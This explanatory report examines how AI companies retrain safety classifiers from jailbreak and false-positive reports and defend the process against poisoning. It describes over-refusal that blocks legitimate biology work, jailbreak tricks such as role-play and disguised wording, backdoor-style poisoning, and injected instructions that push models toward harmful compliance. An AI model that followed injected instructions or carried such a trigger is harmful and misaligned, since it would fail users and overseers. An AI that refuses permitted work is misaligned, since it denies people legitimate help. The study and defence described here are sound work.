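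The new classifier also blocked more legitimate science, with false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions rising from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic suggested adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data, but gave no results. Cunningham and colleagues later suggested something similar, generating examples specifically to teach the classifier where the boundary lies.

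When Sangfor's staff confirm a failure, they routinely collect at least 30 examples and write a description of the boundary. Language models then generate about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new subject such as gambling, all the harmless examples are about gambling too, so the classifier can't use the subject itself as a sign of harm. For example, a request for a winning system at baccarat might be paired with a request for help to stop playing it.

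The system then checks each label against the written boundary. Ming and colleagues found this necessary because a model asked only whether a text is harmful tends to give a betting guide and a warning against gambling the same label. Next, the existing classifier judges each example eight times. Sangfor keeps every example on which the classifier is wrong or uncertain, and adds a smaller number of easy ones.

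| Gambling requests | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 43% | 18% |
| Retrained on difficult examples only | 90% | 8.8% |
| Retrained on difficult and some easy examples | 99% | 1.5% |

Both kinds of error fell sharply, which moving a threshold could not have achieved. The test requests came mostly from real traffic, but presumably Sangfor labelled them according to its own boundary. The figures therefore show that the classifier learned that boundary well, but not whether the boundary was in the right place.

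A round of retraining takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, whereas the same work took 40 to 90 hours by hand. From April to June 2026, Sangfor handled 14 of 15 new threats this way. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, which the models that generate the examples write poorly. People who report problems in such languages will therefore benefit least from synthetic expansion, even though classifiers are probably already weak in those languages.

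### Rewriting the rules instead

A company that takes the rule-based route edits the constitution instead of expanding the reported exchange. The constitution lists permitted subjects, such as the properties of household chemicals, and restricted ones. Each generated request gets its label from the entry used to generate it. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the permitted list as essential for limiting unnecessary refusals, so the company can respond to a complaint about a false positive by adding a line to that list.

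Anthropic's biology update of August 2026 is a large-scale example of this. The company had released Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, so that people in other fields could start using the model while the company refined the classifier. Biologists' complaints were therefore about where the boundary was, and correcting individual mistakes would not have satisfied them. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules, with comments from internal and outside experts, then generated new data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now help people interpret laboratory results and study biology, and give doctors and nurses more support. The number of biology requests that fell back to the weaker model dropped by about 85%.

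It is unclear what the 85% figure covers. In August, Anthropic applied it to biology fallbacks in general. When it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic applied it only to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. If the narrower description is right, professional biologists can't infer anything from the figure about their own requests.

They still could not use Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development, because it handed virology, toxicology and molecular design questions to Opus 5. A rule that allowed such work would be difficult to write without also helping attackers. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make a person's blood pressure collapse. Anthropic gives vetted life scientists access to Mythos 5.1 through a separate programme. The safety margin also remained, so some nearly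 harmless questions still went to Opus 5.

### Speed, breadth and the reporter's wording

Expansion takes hours or days, and the biology rules took weeks. Anthropic has not said which route produced the classifier that blocks Amazon's technique. Speed matters more for some threats than for others. Anthropic assumes that somebody building a biological or chemical weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a repair within days would still interrupt most attempts. It expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available no more than one day in five. Peng and colleagues warn that fast repairs may not be enough when a single answer can do great damage.

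Expansion as Peng and colleagues designed it applies one method of attack to many subjects, while a rule covers one subject, however people ask about it. A new rule about one subject will therefore do little against a jailbreak that works on every subject, and more examples of a jailbreak won't move a boundary that the company has put in the wrong place.

For a company worried about manipulation, the biggest difference is how much of the reporter's wording ends up in the training data. Peng and colleagues prompted their language model to follow the strategy and structure of the observed attack. With only one example, a model can't separate the features that make the attack work from those that are there by chance. If the reported attack names a brand of weedkiller, many of the 1,000 variants may name it too. *Rapid Poison* (2026) describes practical attacks on this process.

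Sangfor's method for disguised requests takes much less from the reporter's examples. A language model identifies how the disguise works, for instance that the attacker writes in classical Chinese and replaces sensitive words with allusions. It then applies the same disguise to plain requests, harmful and harmless, from the company's own collection of more than 100,000. The resulting data keeps the disguise from the reporter's examples but not their subject. For a new harmful subject such as gambling, however, the models imitate the reported examples directly, so the choice of examples matters more.

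Under the rule-based route, a reporter influences the classifier through a sentence in the constitution. A reviewer can read that sentence in seconds, whereas hardly anybody will read 4,000 training examples. But a careless sentence can also do more damage. Suppose a pesticide expert persuades the company to restrict "the toxicity of pesticides to humans" when the danger is making pesticides more toxic to humans. The classifier would then block most questions about exposure, even if every report were true.

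Rules are also easier to keep up to date. Anthropic wants Fable 5's classifiers to block the discovery of software flaws that other widely available models can't find. When another model catches up, requests once labelled harmful become harmless. Changing the rule takes a minute, but someone must then find and replace the examples that came from the old one. Anthropic should therefore record which rule or report each example came from. Sangfor trains every new version from the same starting model on all the examples it has kept, so it can discard a bad round completely. With such a record, it could also remove every example that one reporter prompted.

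### Sorting the pesticide association's 40 files

If the company accepted the pesticide association's labels and generated 2,000 harmful examples in the same proportions, 750 of them would be ordinary health questions. Suppose instead that the company tests every file and finds the following.

| Files | What the company finds | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The classifier already blocked the request | Act against the user and leave the classifier alone |
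| 9 | The same role-playing trick got past the classifier | Expand one or two of them into training examples |
| 6 | A plain request got a dangerous answer because no rule clearly covered it | Write a clearer restricted rule |
| 15 | The request was harmless | Label it harmless and write a clearer permitted rule |

Even the first row requires some cooperation from the pesticide maker that runs the chatbot. The maker is the AI company's customer, and it may be the only one able to identify and block the visitor who asked.

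The nine role-playing files reveal one weakness, and training on all nine would mostly teach the classifier to recognize the association's subject. The company should extract the trick and apply it to harmful requests from many fields. The company also needs harmless role-playing examples, such as a novelist's request for a scene in which a detective questions a farmer. Sangfor's classifier blocked 67% of harmless role-playing requests before Sangfor retrained it on role-play, and fewer than 2% afterwards.

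For the six plain requests, the new rule should describe the dangerous act, such as making a product more poisonous to people or hiding it in food, without naming brands. The association's chemists can comment on the draft because they know which acts are feasible. Doctors and poison centre staff should comment too, since they know what worried people ask.

To cover the 15 health questions, the company should add an explicit line to the permitted list for the health effects of pesticides, safe use, first aid and public criticism of the products. It should not train on the files, because they contain real people's medical worries. It can instead generate new questions of the same kind, such as whether a weedkiller raises the risk of cancer, why a country banned it, or how long to keep a dog off a sprayed lawn. Some should be close to the boundary between what is permitted and what is blocked.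 A parent who asks how much of a product would make a toddler seriously ill uses nearly the same words as a poisoner, so the company has to decide in advance what the model may answer. It could allow the first-aid advice that poison centres already publish but block advice on secretly poisoning someone.

The company should use product names about equally often in the harmful and harmless examples, so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat them as a sign of danger. It should also include products from companies outside the association. The permitted rule must override any general restriction on toxicology, or the question about spray and headaches may still go to the weaker model.

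## Limiting the harm from false or crafted reports

Sorting 40 files by hand is practical when one known sender delivers them once. A company that keeps retraining on reports from many people will sometimes sort them wrongly, and a few reporters will try to cause those mistakes. The company therefore needs defences that limit the damage from bad reports its reviewers miss.

### Attempts to train filters through reports

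*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spam groups marked huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to try to teach Gmail's filter to let such messages through. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein distinguishes this from the opposite attack, in which people report harmless content as abusive to hurt a competitor or take revenge. He advises designers to assume that somebody will use any feedback mechanism against legitimate users.

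Those attacks have ended, but companies now sell a milder version as a service. Email "warmup" services link their customers' accounts, which send each other messages, open them and mark them as not spam, so that email providers come to trust the senders. GMass ran one with more than 80,000 accounts. It closed the service in January 2023 after Google threatened to cut off its access to Gmail, and it admitted that such services work by fooling Google's systems. But in November 2025 Google's marketplace still listed WarmInbox, which advertises simulated opens, clicks and replies from a network of inboxes.

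An older case from the antivirus industry is closer to privileged reporting, because the false samples came through channels that experts trusted. Antivirus firms shared suspicious files, often through the service VirusTotal. In 2010 the Russian firm Kaspersky Lab told VirusTotal that ten harmless files were malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other firms had declared them dangerous, according to *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, a 2015 Reuters report carried by iTnews.

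Two anonymous former employees told Reuters that Kaspersky had secretly sabotaged its rivals on and off for more than ten years, and had done so more after its complaints about copying changed little. They said its engineers put bad code into common files so that competitors' products would mistake the clean originals for malware. Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said an unknown source had done the same to it in 2012. Boris Sharov, who ran a Russian competitor, Dr.Web, also doubted the story when KrebsOnSecurity (2015) interviewed him. In the best-documented case, Microsoft's antivirus program quarantined harmless printer code in March 2013, and Microsoft then found thousands of good files that somebody had altered to look bad. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to that case. Several firms agree that the tampering happened, but nobody has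 established who did it.

Sharov thought a firm could avoid being fooled by analysing every file itself. That would have exposed Kaspersky's ten harmless files, but it would not have been enough for Microsoft, because the doctored printer file did contain bad code and an analyst would have been right to call it malicious. The damage came from the file's resemblance to the clean original. A crafted report about a real attack works the same way. AVG, another antivirus firm, said the waves of bad samples it had received about four times a year stopped after it built special filters and improved its detection engine.

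False reports can also do harm without retraining. In December 2024, software from BrandShield, a brand-protection company, wrongly reported a page on Itch.io, a marketplace for independent games, as phishing. The company that managed the site's web address automatically disabled that address without human review, taking the whole marketplace offline for hours, according to press reports collected in OECD's *AI Error Causes Itch.io Domain Takedown* (2024). Bursztein had warned against this kind of direct link between a report and a penalty.

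### How much bad data it takes

A few bad training examples can change a model's behavior even when they are mixed with many good ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues found this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The aim was for each model to write gibberish whenever it met the phrase and behave normally otherwise. About 250 documents were enough at every size, but 100 were not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data.

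The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and smaller round of training that is closer to how companies build classifiers. They tried to make a model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of bad examples, even when they increased the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000.

Attacking the classifier was probably easier in these experiments than it would be through false reports, because a secret trigger phrase appears nowhere in the clean data, so no clean example counteracts what the model learns about it. Someone who wants a classifier to block health questions about weedkiller has to overcome every harmless training example that mentions weedkiller. For an obscure subject, though, the company may have no such examples.

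The attackers in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) had less control, since they could only write prompts and rate the answers. They got a chatbot to produce a false statement some of the time and approved it whenever it appeared. After training that included 100 such ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, a 7-billion-parameter model chose the false answer to multiple-choice questions about financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any bad ratings. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check would not have revealed the problem.

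When the researchers asked open-ended questions instead, the model mostly did not repeat the false facts. In a preliminary run with 5,000 bad ratings out of 10,000, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. However, it wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended tasks after only 200 bad ratings out of 2,000. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to train a model to prefer something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. A classifier only chooses between blocking and allowing, so the multiple-choice results may be more relevant. But nobody checked the ratings before they were used in training, and a company can check reports.

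The closest experiment to report-driven retraining is *Rapid Poison*, in which bad data making up about 1% of the training set caused severe errors, both false positives and false negatives. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless. Neither result shows that a share below 1% is safe.

### Treating the report as untrusted text

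Several language models may read a report before it enters the training data. One may judge whether the reported answer is dangerous, another may expand the report into new examples, and a third may check the labels. Each should treat the report only as material to examine, but language models sometimes follow instructions in such material or give too much weight to its arguments.

*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) examines how arguments can be used against AI moderators. A model first judges whether a text is hateful. It then judges the text again after reading a note, written in the style of a human reviewer, that argues for the opposite verdict. The attack succeeds if a correct verdict flips, either clearing a hateful text or condemning a harmless one. To defend against this, an AI company should show the model that grades a reported exchange only the exchange and the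 company's written rules, not the reporter's opinion. A specialist can read the reporter's arguments afterwards, since some of them will be right.

The reporter's wording should also travel as short a distance as possible:

1. Store the original report where the training software can't read it.
2. Have a person write a short description of the weakness, covering the method of attack, the kind of harm and the rule that the request breaks.
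3. Generate training examples from that description.
4. Check each example and its label against the written rules before adding it to the training set.

Sangfor already does something close to this for disguised requests by extracting the disguise and applying it to requests from its own collection. Its label check would also catch many of the harmless requests that synthetic expansion sometimes accidentally produces.

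Rewriting a report removes some kinds of manipulation better than others. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied false claims planted in the public comments on web pages, which developers may later collect as training data. Automatic rewriting removed crude material such as gibberish and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of the misleading claims survived. A company should expect the same with reports. A summary will usually omit a hidden instruction, but it may repeat a false claim that a question about weedkiller and cancer is part of a harassment campaign.

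The short description also has a drawback. Peng and colleagues had their expansion model imitate the structure of the observed attack, and some of the benefit probably came from details that a summary would drop. For a new and dangerous jailbreak, the company might accept more of the original wording and have a person read a larger sample of the results.

### Screening reports and hardening the expansion model

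A company can also have a language model screen each report for signs of tampering before anyone expands it. *Rapid Poison* tested this on 300 clean reports and 126 bad ones. The screen wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean reports and missed 10.3% of the bad ones. It missed 24.1% of the type of bad report that was hardest to spot.

Suppose a company gets 1,000 reports and 20 of them are bad. At those rates, the screen would catch about 18 of the bad reports but also flag 37 honest ones. Because two-thirds of the flagged reports would be honest, the company should send them to a person instead of rejecting them automatically. With automatic rejection, a reporter whose warning was genuine might never learn why the company ignored it.

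Cleaning a flagged report works less well than setting it aside. When the researchers had the suspicious parts removed from correctly flagged reports, 35% ended up empty and 56% still contained traces of the manipulation. It is safer to go back to the reporter, or to have a specialist reproduce the attack from scratch.

Ordinary data filters don't reliably stop crafted reports, because they look for poor quality and a manipulator can write well. In Graf and colleagues' study, 5.5% of pages with planted comments survived filtering, compared with 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments, so the filters removed both at similar rates. A planted comment had about a 1 in 770 chance of reaching the training data, after also accounting for pages that don't allow comments and comments that the collection software misses. A crafted report from a fast-track reporter is far more likely to reach the training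 data, and synthetic expansion then generates more examples from it.

An expansion model that is harder to manipulate reduces the harm from crafted reports that the screen misses. *Rapid Poison* tested this by using Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes. With SecAlign as the expansion model, the share of harmless law questions that the retrained classifier wrongly blocked fell from 98% to zero. This was a single test against fixed attacks, however, and the researchers expect attackers who adapt to the defence to do better. They cite other work that has defeated SecAlign. They warn that a model specialised for rewording might resist manipulation better but would probably produce worse training examples than the leading models.

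Neither defence would have helped with the pesticide association's 15 health questions. Real people had asked them, so the files contained no hidden instructions or signs of tampering. The company needs a limit that applies even to reports that look normal.

### Capping one reporter's share

Bursztein recommends that no small group of users account for a large part of the training data. For reports that go through synthetic expansion, the company can calculate in advance how many to accept from each reporter. If it accepts *r* reports from one reporter and generates *k* examples from each, that reporter's share of a training set of *N* examples is *rk*/*N*. To keep that share at or below a cap *c*, the company can accept at most *cN*/*k* reports from that reporter.

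If the company expanded each of the association's 40 reports into 50 examples, it would get 2,000 examples, or 2% of a training set of 100,000. A cap of 0.5% would allow 500 examples, which is enough for 10 reports.

| Case | Reports | Examples from each | Training set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the association's reports | 40 | 50 | 100,000 | 2% |
| The same reporter under a 0.5% cap | 10 | 50 | 100,000 | 0.5% |
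| All the reports, expanded less | 40 | 12 | 100,000 | 0.48% |
| All the reports in a small update | 40 | 50 | 10,000 | 20% |
| The *Rapid Poison* experiment | 18 | about 3 | 6,000 | 0.9% |

The third case is often the best way to meet a cap, because the company keeps the variety of all 40 reports and only generates fewer variants of each. The fourth case shows why the definition of *N* matters. A company that updates an existing classifier on a small batch of new data should calculate the share within that batch, because a reporter who supplied 0.5% of all the data the company has ever collected may have supplied a fifth of the data in the latest update.

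The opposite mistake is to restart the count each round. A company that accepts 10 reports in each of four rounds and keeps the old examples ends up with all 40.

A small share of the whole training set can also be a large share of the examples on one subject. If the company has 1,000 other examples that mention pesticides, the association's 500 would make up a third of the total. A second cap should therefore apply within each subject. If the company can't meet it by accepting fewer reports, it can write more examples of its own, particularly harmless ones.

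A percentage cap also allows each reporter more examples as the training set grows. At a million examples, a 0.5% cap lets one reporter supply 5,000. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number of bad examples can matter more than their share, so the company should also set a fixed maximum and apply whichever limit is lower. No experiment has established what that maximum should be. Even the 500 examples in the pesticide case are twice the 250 documents that were enough in their study, although that study tested a different kind of attack. The 0.5% cap is half the share that did severe damage in *Rapid Poison*, which is a small safety margin.

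A cap on examples doesn't limit an expert's influence over the constitution. If an expert persuades the company to add one restricted rule, the company may generate thousands of examples from that rule without using a report. The company should count those examples towards the expert's cap if nobody else asked for the rule.

In the pesticide case, careful sorting would keep the association well below any of these limits. The company would expand only one or two of the role-playing files, producing at most 100 examples, or 0.1% of the set. The cap matters if a hurried reviewer accepts all 40.

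### False identities and colluding reporters

A cap on reports applies to each identity that the company believes is a separate reporter. If the cap is 10, someone with four identities can get 40 reports accepted. Bursztein says that limits on accounts and internet addresses have helped create black markets where people buy more of both.

False identities are harder to obtain in a fast-track channel, where the company can check who runs and funds an organisation. In an open channel, the company could place all unverified reporters under one shared cap, so that creating extra accounts brings no advantage. A flood of reports could then use up the cap and crowd out an honest stranger with a serious finding, so the company should prioritise reports by severity rather than order of arrival.

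Identity checks don't stop real people from working together. The accounts in GMass's network belonged to customers who each had a reason to take part. Similarly, the pesticide association could ask 12 member firms to report separately. At 10 reports each, they would supply 6,000 examples, or 6% of the set, and every firm would pass an identity check. A company can counter this by applying one cap to all reporters who share an owner, a main funder or a campaign. The interests it recorded when checking their reports would help it find these links. Undeclared cooperation is harder to prove, but near-identical wording or a sudden run of reports on an obscure subject should prompt questions.

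Honest people also report the same thing in the same week when a jailbreak spreads online. If the company treats every cluster of reports as collusion, it will ignore its best evidence that a problem is common. It can instead merge all reports of the same weakness into one finding and expand that finding into training examples once. Many independent reports would then move the finding up the queue but not increase the number of training examples. Merging would also prevent a bounty hunter from adding training examples by splitting one finding into 20. It would not stop colluders who report many different weaknesses in the same subject, so the subject cap is still necessary.

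### When the capped reporter is honest

A cap on the number of reports used from each reporter restricts the best specialists most. A laboratory with unusual knowledge of nerve agents might find 60 separate ways past a classifier. With a cap of 10 reports, the company would leave 50 real weaknesses out of its training data, and other reporters may be unable to find them.

Bursztein also suggests giving each extra report less weight, which makes the cut-off more gradual. If the first report counts fully and each later one counts 90% as much as the one before, the total weight of *n* reports is (1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>)/0.1, which stays below 10 however many the reporter sends. Forty reports weigh as much as 9.85 full ones. The company can apply the weights by generating 50 examples from the first report, 45 from the second, and so on.

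The fortieth report would count for less than 2% of a full one, so the order matters. If the company ordered reports by date, a laboratory's most dangerous jailbreak would count for almost nothing if the laboratory found it last. The company should rank reports by severity first, using its own grades, and prefer those that reveal different weaknesses.

The company can also relax the cap as it becomes less dependent on the reporter. If the company's own specialists reproduce a failure and write new examples without copying the report, or an independent body confirms the finding, those examples need not count towards the laboratory's own limit. They should still count towards the subject's limit, because the laboratory chose what everyone investigated. The cap restricts only training, so the company can meanwhile suspend abusive accounts or lower the classifier's threshold for a few days.

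Some cases will still justify an exception to the cap. Someone other than the laboratory's usual contact at the company should approve it, record the reason and set a date to review it. If the company grants exceptions mainly to its largest customers, the cap will restrict only reporters without influence.

### Source records and removing one source's data

A company can't enforce a cap, or undo a mistake, unless it knows where its training examples came from. Each example should carry a record of:

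- the report or rule behind it, the reporter, and any group the reporter belongs to;
- the person or model that wrote it, and the person or model that labelled it;
- the version of the constitution that applied;
- every classifier trained on it.

Synthetic expansion makes it easy to lose the record of whose report led to each example. A model may produce 50 variants from one report and then 50 more from each variant. Unless the company copies the record to every generation, it won't know who prompted the resulting 2,500 examples.

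With complete records, the company can measure a reporter's influence by training the classifier with and without that reporter's data, then comparing the two versions' verdicts on the same requests. If removing the association's data changes the verdict on hundreds of ordinary questions about garden chemicals, the company has found the problem before any user does. Because training involves some randomness, two classifiers trained on identical data will also disagree sometimes, so the company should first measure how often that happens.

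This is practical for a small classifier. Anthropic took 30 to 40 minutes to build the one in its synthetic expansion test. At 40 minutes each, testing 20 major reporters one at a time would take about 13 hours, or less on several machines. Testing thousands of occasional reporters individually would be excessive, but the company could remove them in groups.

The comparison can miss collusion between reporters. If four of them supply similar examples, each looks harmless, because the classifier learns the same thing from the other three when any one is removed. The company should therefore also run the comparison with everything about one finding removed, or everything from one suspected group.

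The same records let the company repair the classifier after release. The company has to go back to a version from before the bad examples entered and retrain on everything else, because deleting the examples from storage doesn't undo what the current classifier has learned from them. Training the damaged version on more good data is a weaker remedy. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly reduced the effect of bad examples on a language model, though the speed depended on how they had mixed the bad examples in.

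Some influence from bad reports will survive even a full retraining. The company may have rewritten a rule because of them, or used the damaged classifier to choose which later examples were difficult enough to keep. Sangfor uses its current classifier to make this kind of choice. The records should therefore cover rules and selection decisions as well as examples. Removing data may also make the repaired classifier miss real attacks again. The association's 40 files included genuine attacks, so the company should write its own examples of those attacks before deleting the association's data.

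### Voting among classifiers

The company could instead limit a reporter's influence by training several classifiers on separate parts of the data. If it trains five and puts everything from one reporter into the same part, that reporter can corrupt only one of them. For each request, the classifiers vote and the majority decides. Bursztein mentions a similar design as a way to protect private training data.

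Majority voting protects a verdict better when more of the classifiers agree on it. If a manipulator controls *b* of *n* classifiers, a verdict that would have received *M* votes without interference is safe as long as *M* − *b* is more than half of *n*. Suppose four of five classifiers would allow a question about weedkiller. If a manipulator corrupts one of the four, three still allow it and the question gets through. If only three would have allowed it, corrupting one of them is enough to block it. Voting therefore gives little protection in borderline cases, where manipulators have the most to gain.

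False identities weaken this defence further. Someone with four identities, each assigned at random to one of five parts, has a 77% chance of reaching at least three parts, a majority. Using more parts makes this harder but gives each classifier less data to learn from. If the company can identify related reporters, putting them in the same part is the better defence.

The largest drawback is that voting can also block an honest expert's examples. If only one laboratory knows about a jailbreak, its examples reach one classifier, and the other four will probably outvote it, just as they would if the laboratory were lying. The company could give all five classifiers the examples that its own staff have checked and written, and keep only the less certain material separate. But a mistake in the shared examples would then reach every classifier, as would a flaw in the model they were all built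 from.

Five classifiers also cost about five times as much to run as one, though the expense would be manageable in a design like Anthropic's, where the probe passes only a small part of the traffic to the larger classifier. A company that doesn't want to pay for this, or to lose the experts' warnings, can use the vote only during retraining, to find data that needs review. When one classifier disagrees with the other four about a kind of request, a specialist checks which reporter's data that classifier was trained on and decides whether it is right. Users' requests still pass through a single classifier, trained on all the data that passed the review.

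## Testing a retrained classifier before and after release

Caps and source records reduce the chance that bad reports will damage a classifier, but the company still has to check for damage, and the overall false positive rate can hide it. Suppose that questions about pesticides and health make up 0.1% of harmless requests, and that a classifier retrained on the association's files blocks all of them. The overall rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points, which is easy to dismiss as noise. On a service that handles 100 million harmless requests a day, that is 100,000 more blocked requests every day.

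Even that small rise can disappear if the company resets the threshold after retraining to keep its refusal rate unchanged, as Peng and colleagues did. The classifier will then offset the pesticide questions it blocks by blocking less of everything else, possibly including attacks.

The launch of Fable 5 showed that an average can differ greatly from what one group of users experiences. Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, even though most biology and chemistry requests went to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports the same contrast in outside tests. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, saw the weaker model take over on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, while Vals AI, another testing firm, recorded refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic had chosen and announced those blocks,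 but retraining on a skewed set of reports could accidentally cause similar blocking in a smaller subject.

### Four tests before release

The first test checks whether the classifier blocks the reported prompt and variants that were not in its training data. Without these variants, the test would only measure whether the classifier had memorized its training examples. Somebody who hasn't seen those examples should write the variants, for instance by moving the association's role-playing trick to another subject or language. If the report was about a false positive, the classifier should instead allow the request and its variants.

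The next test uses older attacks, because training on new examples can weaken a classifier against attacks it used to stop. Cunningham and colleagues kept about 7,000 exchanges for this purpose, all from human attackers whose work had never entered the training data. Excluding everything from an attacker is stricter than excluding individual prompts, since one attacker's prompts tend to resemble each other. A company could likewise reserve everything from a few reporters for testing. A good result shows only that old attacks still fail, because the attackers were trying to beat an earlier classifier.

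The third test measures false positives separately for each type of harmless request. For cybersecurity, the types can come from Anthropic's published list of benign uses, which includes debugging, log analysis, installing patches, studying for certificates and asking about historical vulnerabilities. The company should run the old and new classifiers on the same prompts and count how many only the old one blocks and how many only the new one blocks. If each blocks 12 of 300 prompts, the totals match, but the blocked prompts may differ. Government testers examined Fable 5's new classifier, but Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding and debugging requests it would flag.

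The last test uses harmless requests close to the reported subject, where retraining is most likely to have done damage. *Safety for Whom?*, a September 2026 paper on controlling what models refuse, offers a useful design. It pairs harmless prompts with harmful ones on the same subject, and includes political subjects. For the pesticide association, one pair might be a question about how long to keep a dog off a sprayed lawn and a request for a way to poison the neighbour's dog. The set should name the members' products and include criticism of them, such as a question about a lawsuit over a weedkiller.

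Some of the harmless requests should resemble the reported attack in form rather than subject. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of harmless requests that used role-play, hypothetical scenarios and other devices typical of jailbreaks. A classifier trained on the association's nine role-playing files could easily start blocking novelists' harmless requests too. The association shouldn't write either set, because it would leave out questions it hadn't thought of or would prefer to see blocked.

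### How many prompts a slice needs

If a classifier blocks a share *p* of the requests in a slice, the chance that it blocks none of *n* independent prompts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 300 prompts and a true block rate of 1%, the chance is 4.9%. So if a test of 300 harmless prompts produces no blocks, the company can say with 95% confidence that the true block rate is below about 1%. For other test sizes with no blocks, the limit is roughly 3/*n*.

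| Harmless prompts tested, none blocked | True rate is below, with 95% confidence | Chance of this result if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | under 0.01% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | practically zero |

A company therefore learns little from a test of 30 prompts, and random sampling won't produce 300 on a rare subject. A random sample of 5,000 harmless conversations, about as many as Anthropic used to measure refusals for its first system, would contain about five questions on pesticides and health. Finding 300 would take about 300,000 conversations, so the company has to search for such questions by subject or write them.

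The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent and typical of what people ask. If a language model rewords one question 300 times, testers may learn little about how the classifier handles any other question. Real requests make better test prompts, and Anthropic intends to use the Fable 5 traffic it stores partly to find and reduce false positives.

When the company tests many slices, some can pass by chance. If 100 slices each had a true false positive rate of 1%, about five would show no blocks in tests of 300 prompts each. The company should therefore test the slices nearest the report with larger samples. It also has to decide what rate it can accept, since a 1% rate on 100,000 harmless questions a day means 1,000 wrong blocks.

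### What over-refusal benchmarks cover and miss

Researchers have published sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous, to measure how often models refuse them. One of the best known, XSTest, contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. Many of the safe prompts use alarming words innocently. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a computer program. A model described in *Safe Transformer* (2026) refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but answered only 32% of the safe ones.

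Such benchmarks find errors that ordinary tests miss. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined two defences that refused under 1% of questions on average in standard tests of reasoning, mathematics and coding. On XSTest, the same defences raised the refusal rate by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points over the undefended model. The classifier in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) did better, wrongly flagging 4% of XSTest's safe prompts (about ten).

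A model's measured refusal rate depends heavily on the benchmark. In *UpSafe°C* (2025), the same unmodified model completely refused 26.2% of the prompts in a difficult part of OR-Bench and 2.9% of the English prompts in MORBench. A company that published only the second figure would give the wrong impression, even though the figure was accurate.

None of these benchmarks can replace the fourth test. A good score on XSTest shows that the classifier doesn't block harmless prompts just because they contain the word "kill", but it may still block a question about weedkiller and cancer. Even a perfect score on 250 prompts only puts the false-positive rate below about 1.2%, and only for prompts of that kind. The prompts are also public, so a developer can train on them, deliberately or by accident. Public benchmarks are most useful for detecting a general rise in false positives.

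### Silent trials and staged release

A test set contains only requests that someone thought to include. In a silent trial, which engineers call a shadow deployment, the new classifier scores real traffic, but only the old one decides what to block. Cunningham and colleagues ran their month-long trial this way.

The most useful product of a silent trial is the list of requests on which the two classifiers disagree. On a service with 100 million harmless requests a day, even a one-day trial on 1% of traffic would include about 1,000 questions on pesticides and health. If the new classifier blocked them all, they would stand out once somebody sorted the disagreements by subject. People have to read a sample of the disagreements, because some of the new blocks may be correct. Similarly, the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured is the share of requests flagged, some of which may have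 been real attacks.

Users don't notice a silent trial, so it can't show how they react to being blocked. To learn that, the company can release the classifier in stages, perhaps to 1% of users, then 10%, then half, then everyone. It should assign whole accounts to the new classifier. If it assigned individual requests at random, an attacker could resend a blocked prompt until it reached the old classifier.

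The company should write down its stop conditions before the first stage. It might halt the release if the block rate in any slice rises by more than one percentage point, if appeals per 1,000 users double, or if any attack from the old collection works again. Staff who have spent weeks on a fix can explain away bad figures once the release is under way, so someone outside the team should have the power to stop it.

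Stopping is useful only if the company can restore the previous version quickly. An outage on 5 December 2025 at Cloudflare, whose network carries a large share of the world's web traffic, shows how that can go wrong. The company was protecting its customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a common tool for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers released the main change gradually. When it proved incompatible with an internal testing tool, they switched the tool off through another system, which sent that second change to every server within seconds. The failures affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic and lasted about 25 minutes.

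The switch that caused the outage was an emergency control for disabling faulty rules. Engineers had used it many times, but never on that type of rule, where it triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. A company that relies on rollback therefore has to rehearse the rollback with the classifier it is about to release. Cloudflare had promised gradual release for such changes after another outage less than three weeks earlier, but had not finished the work.

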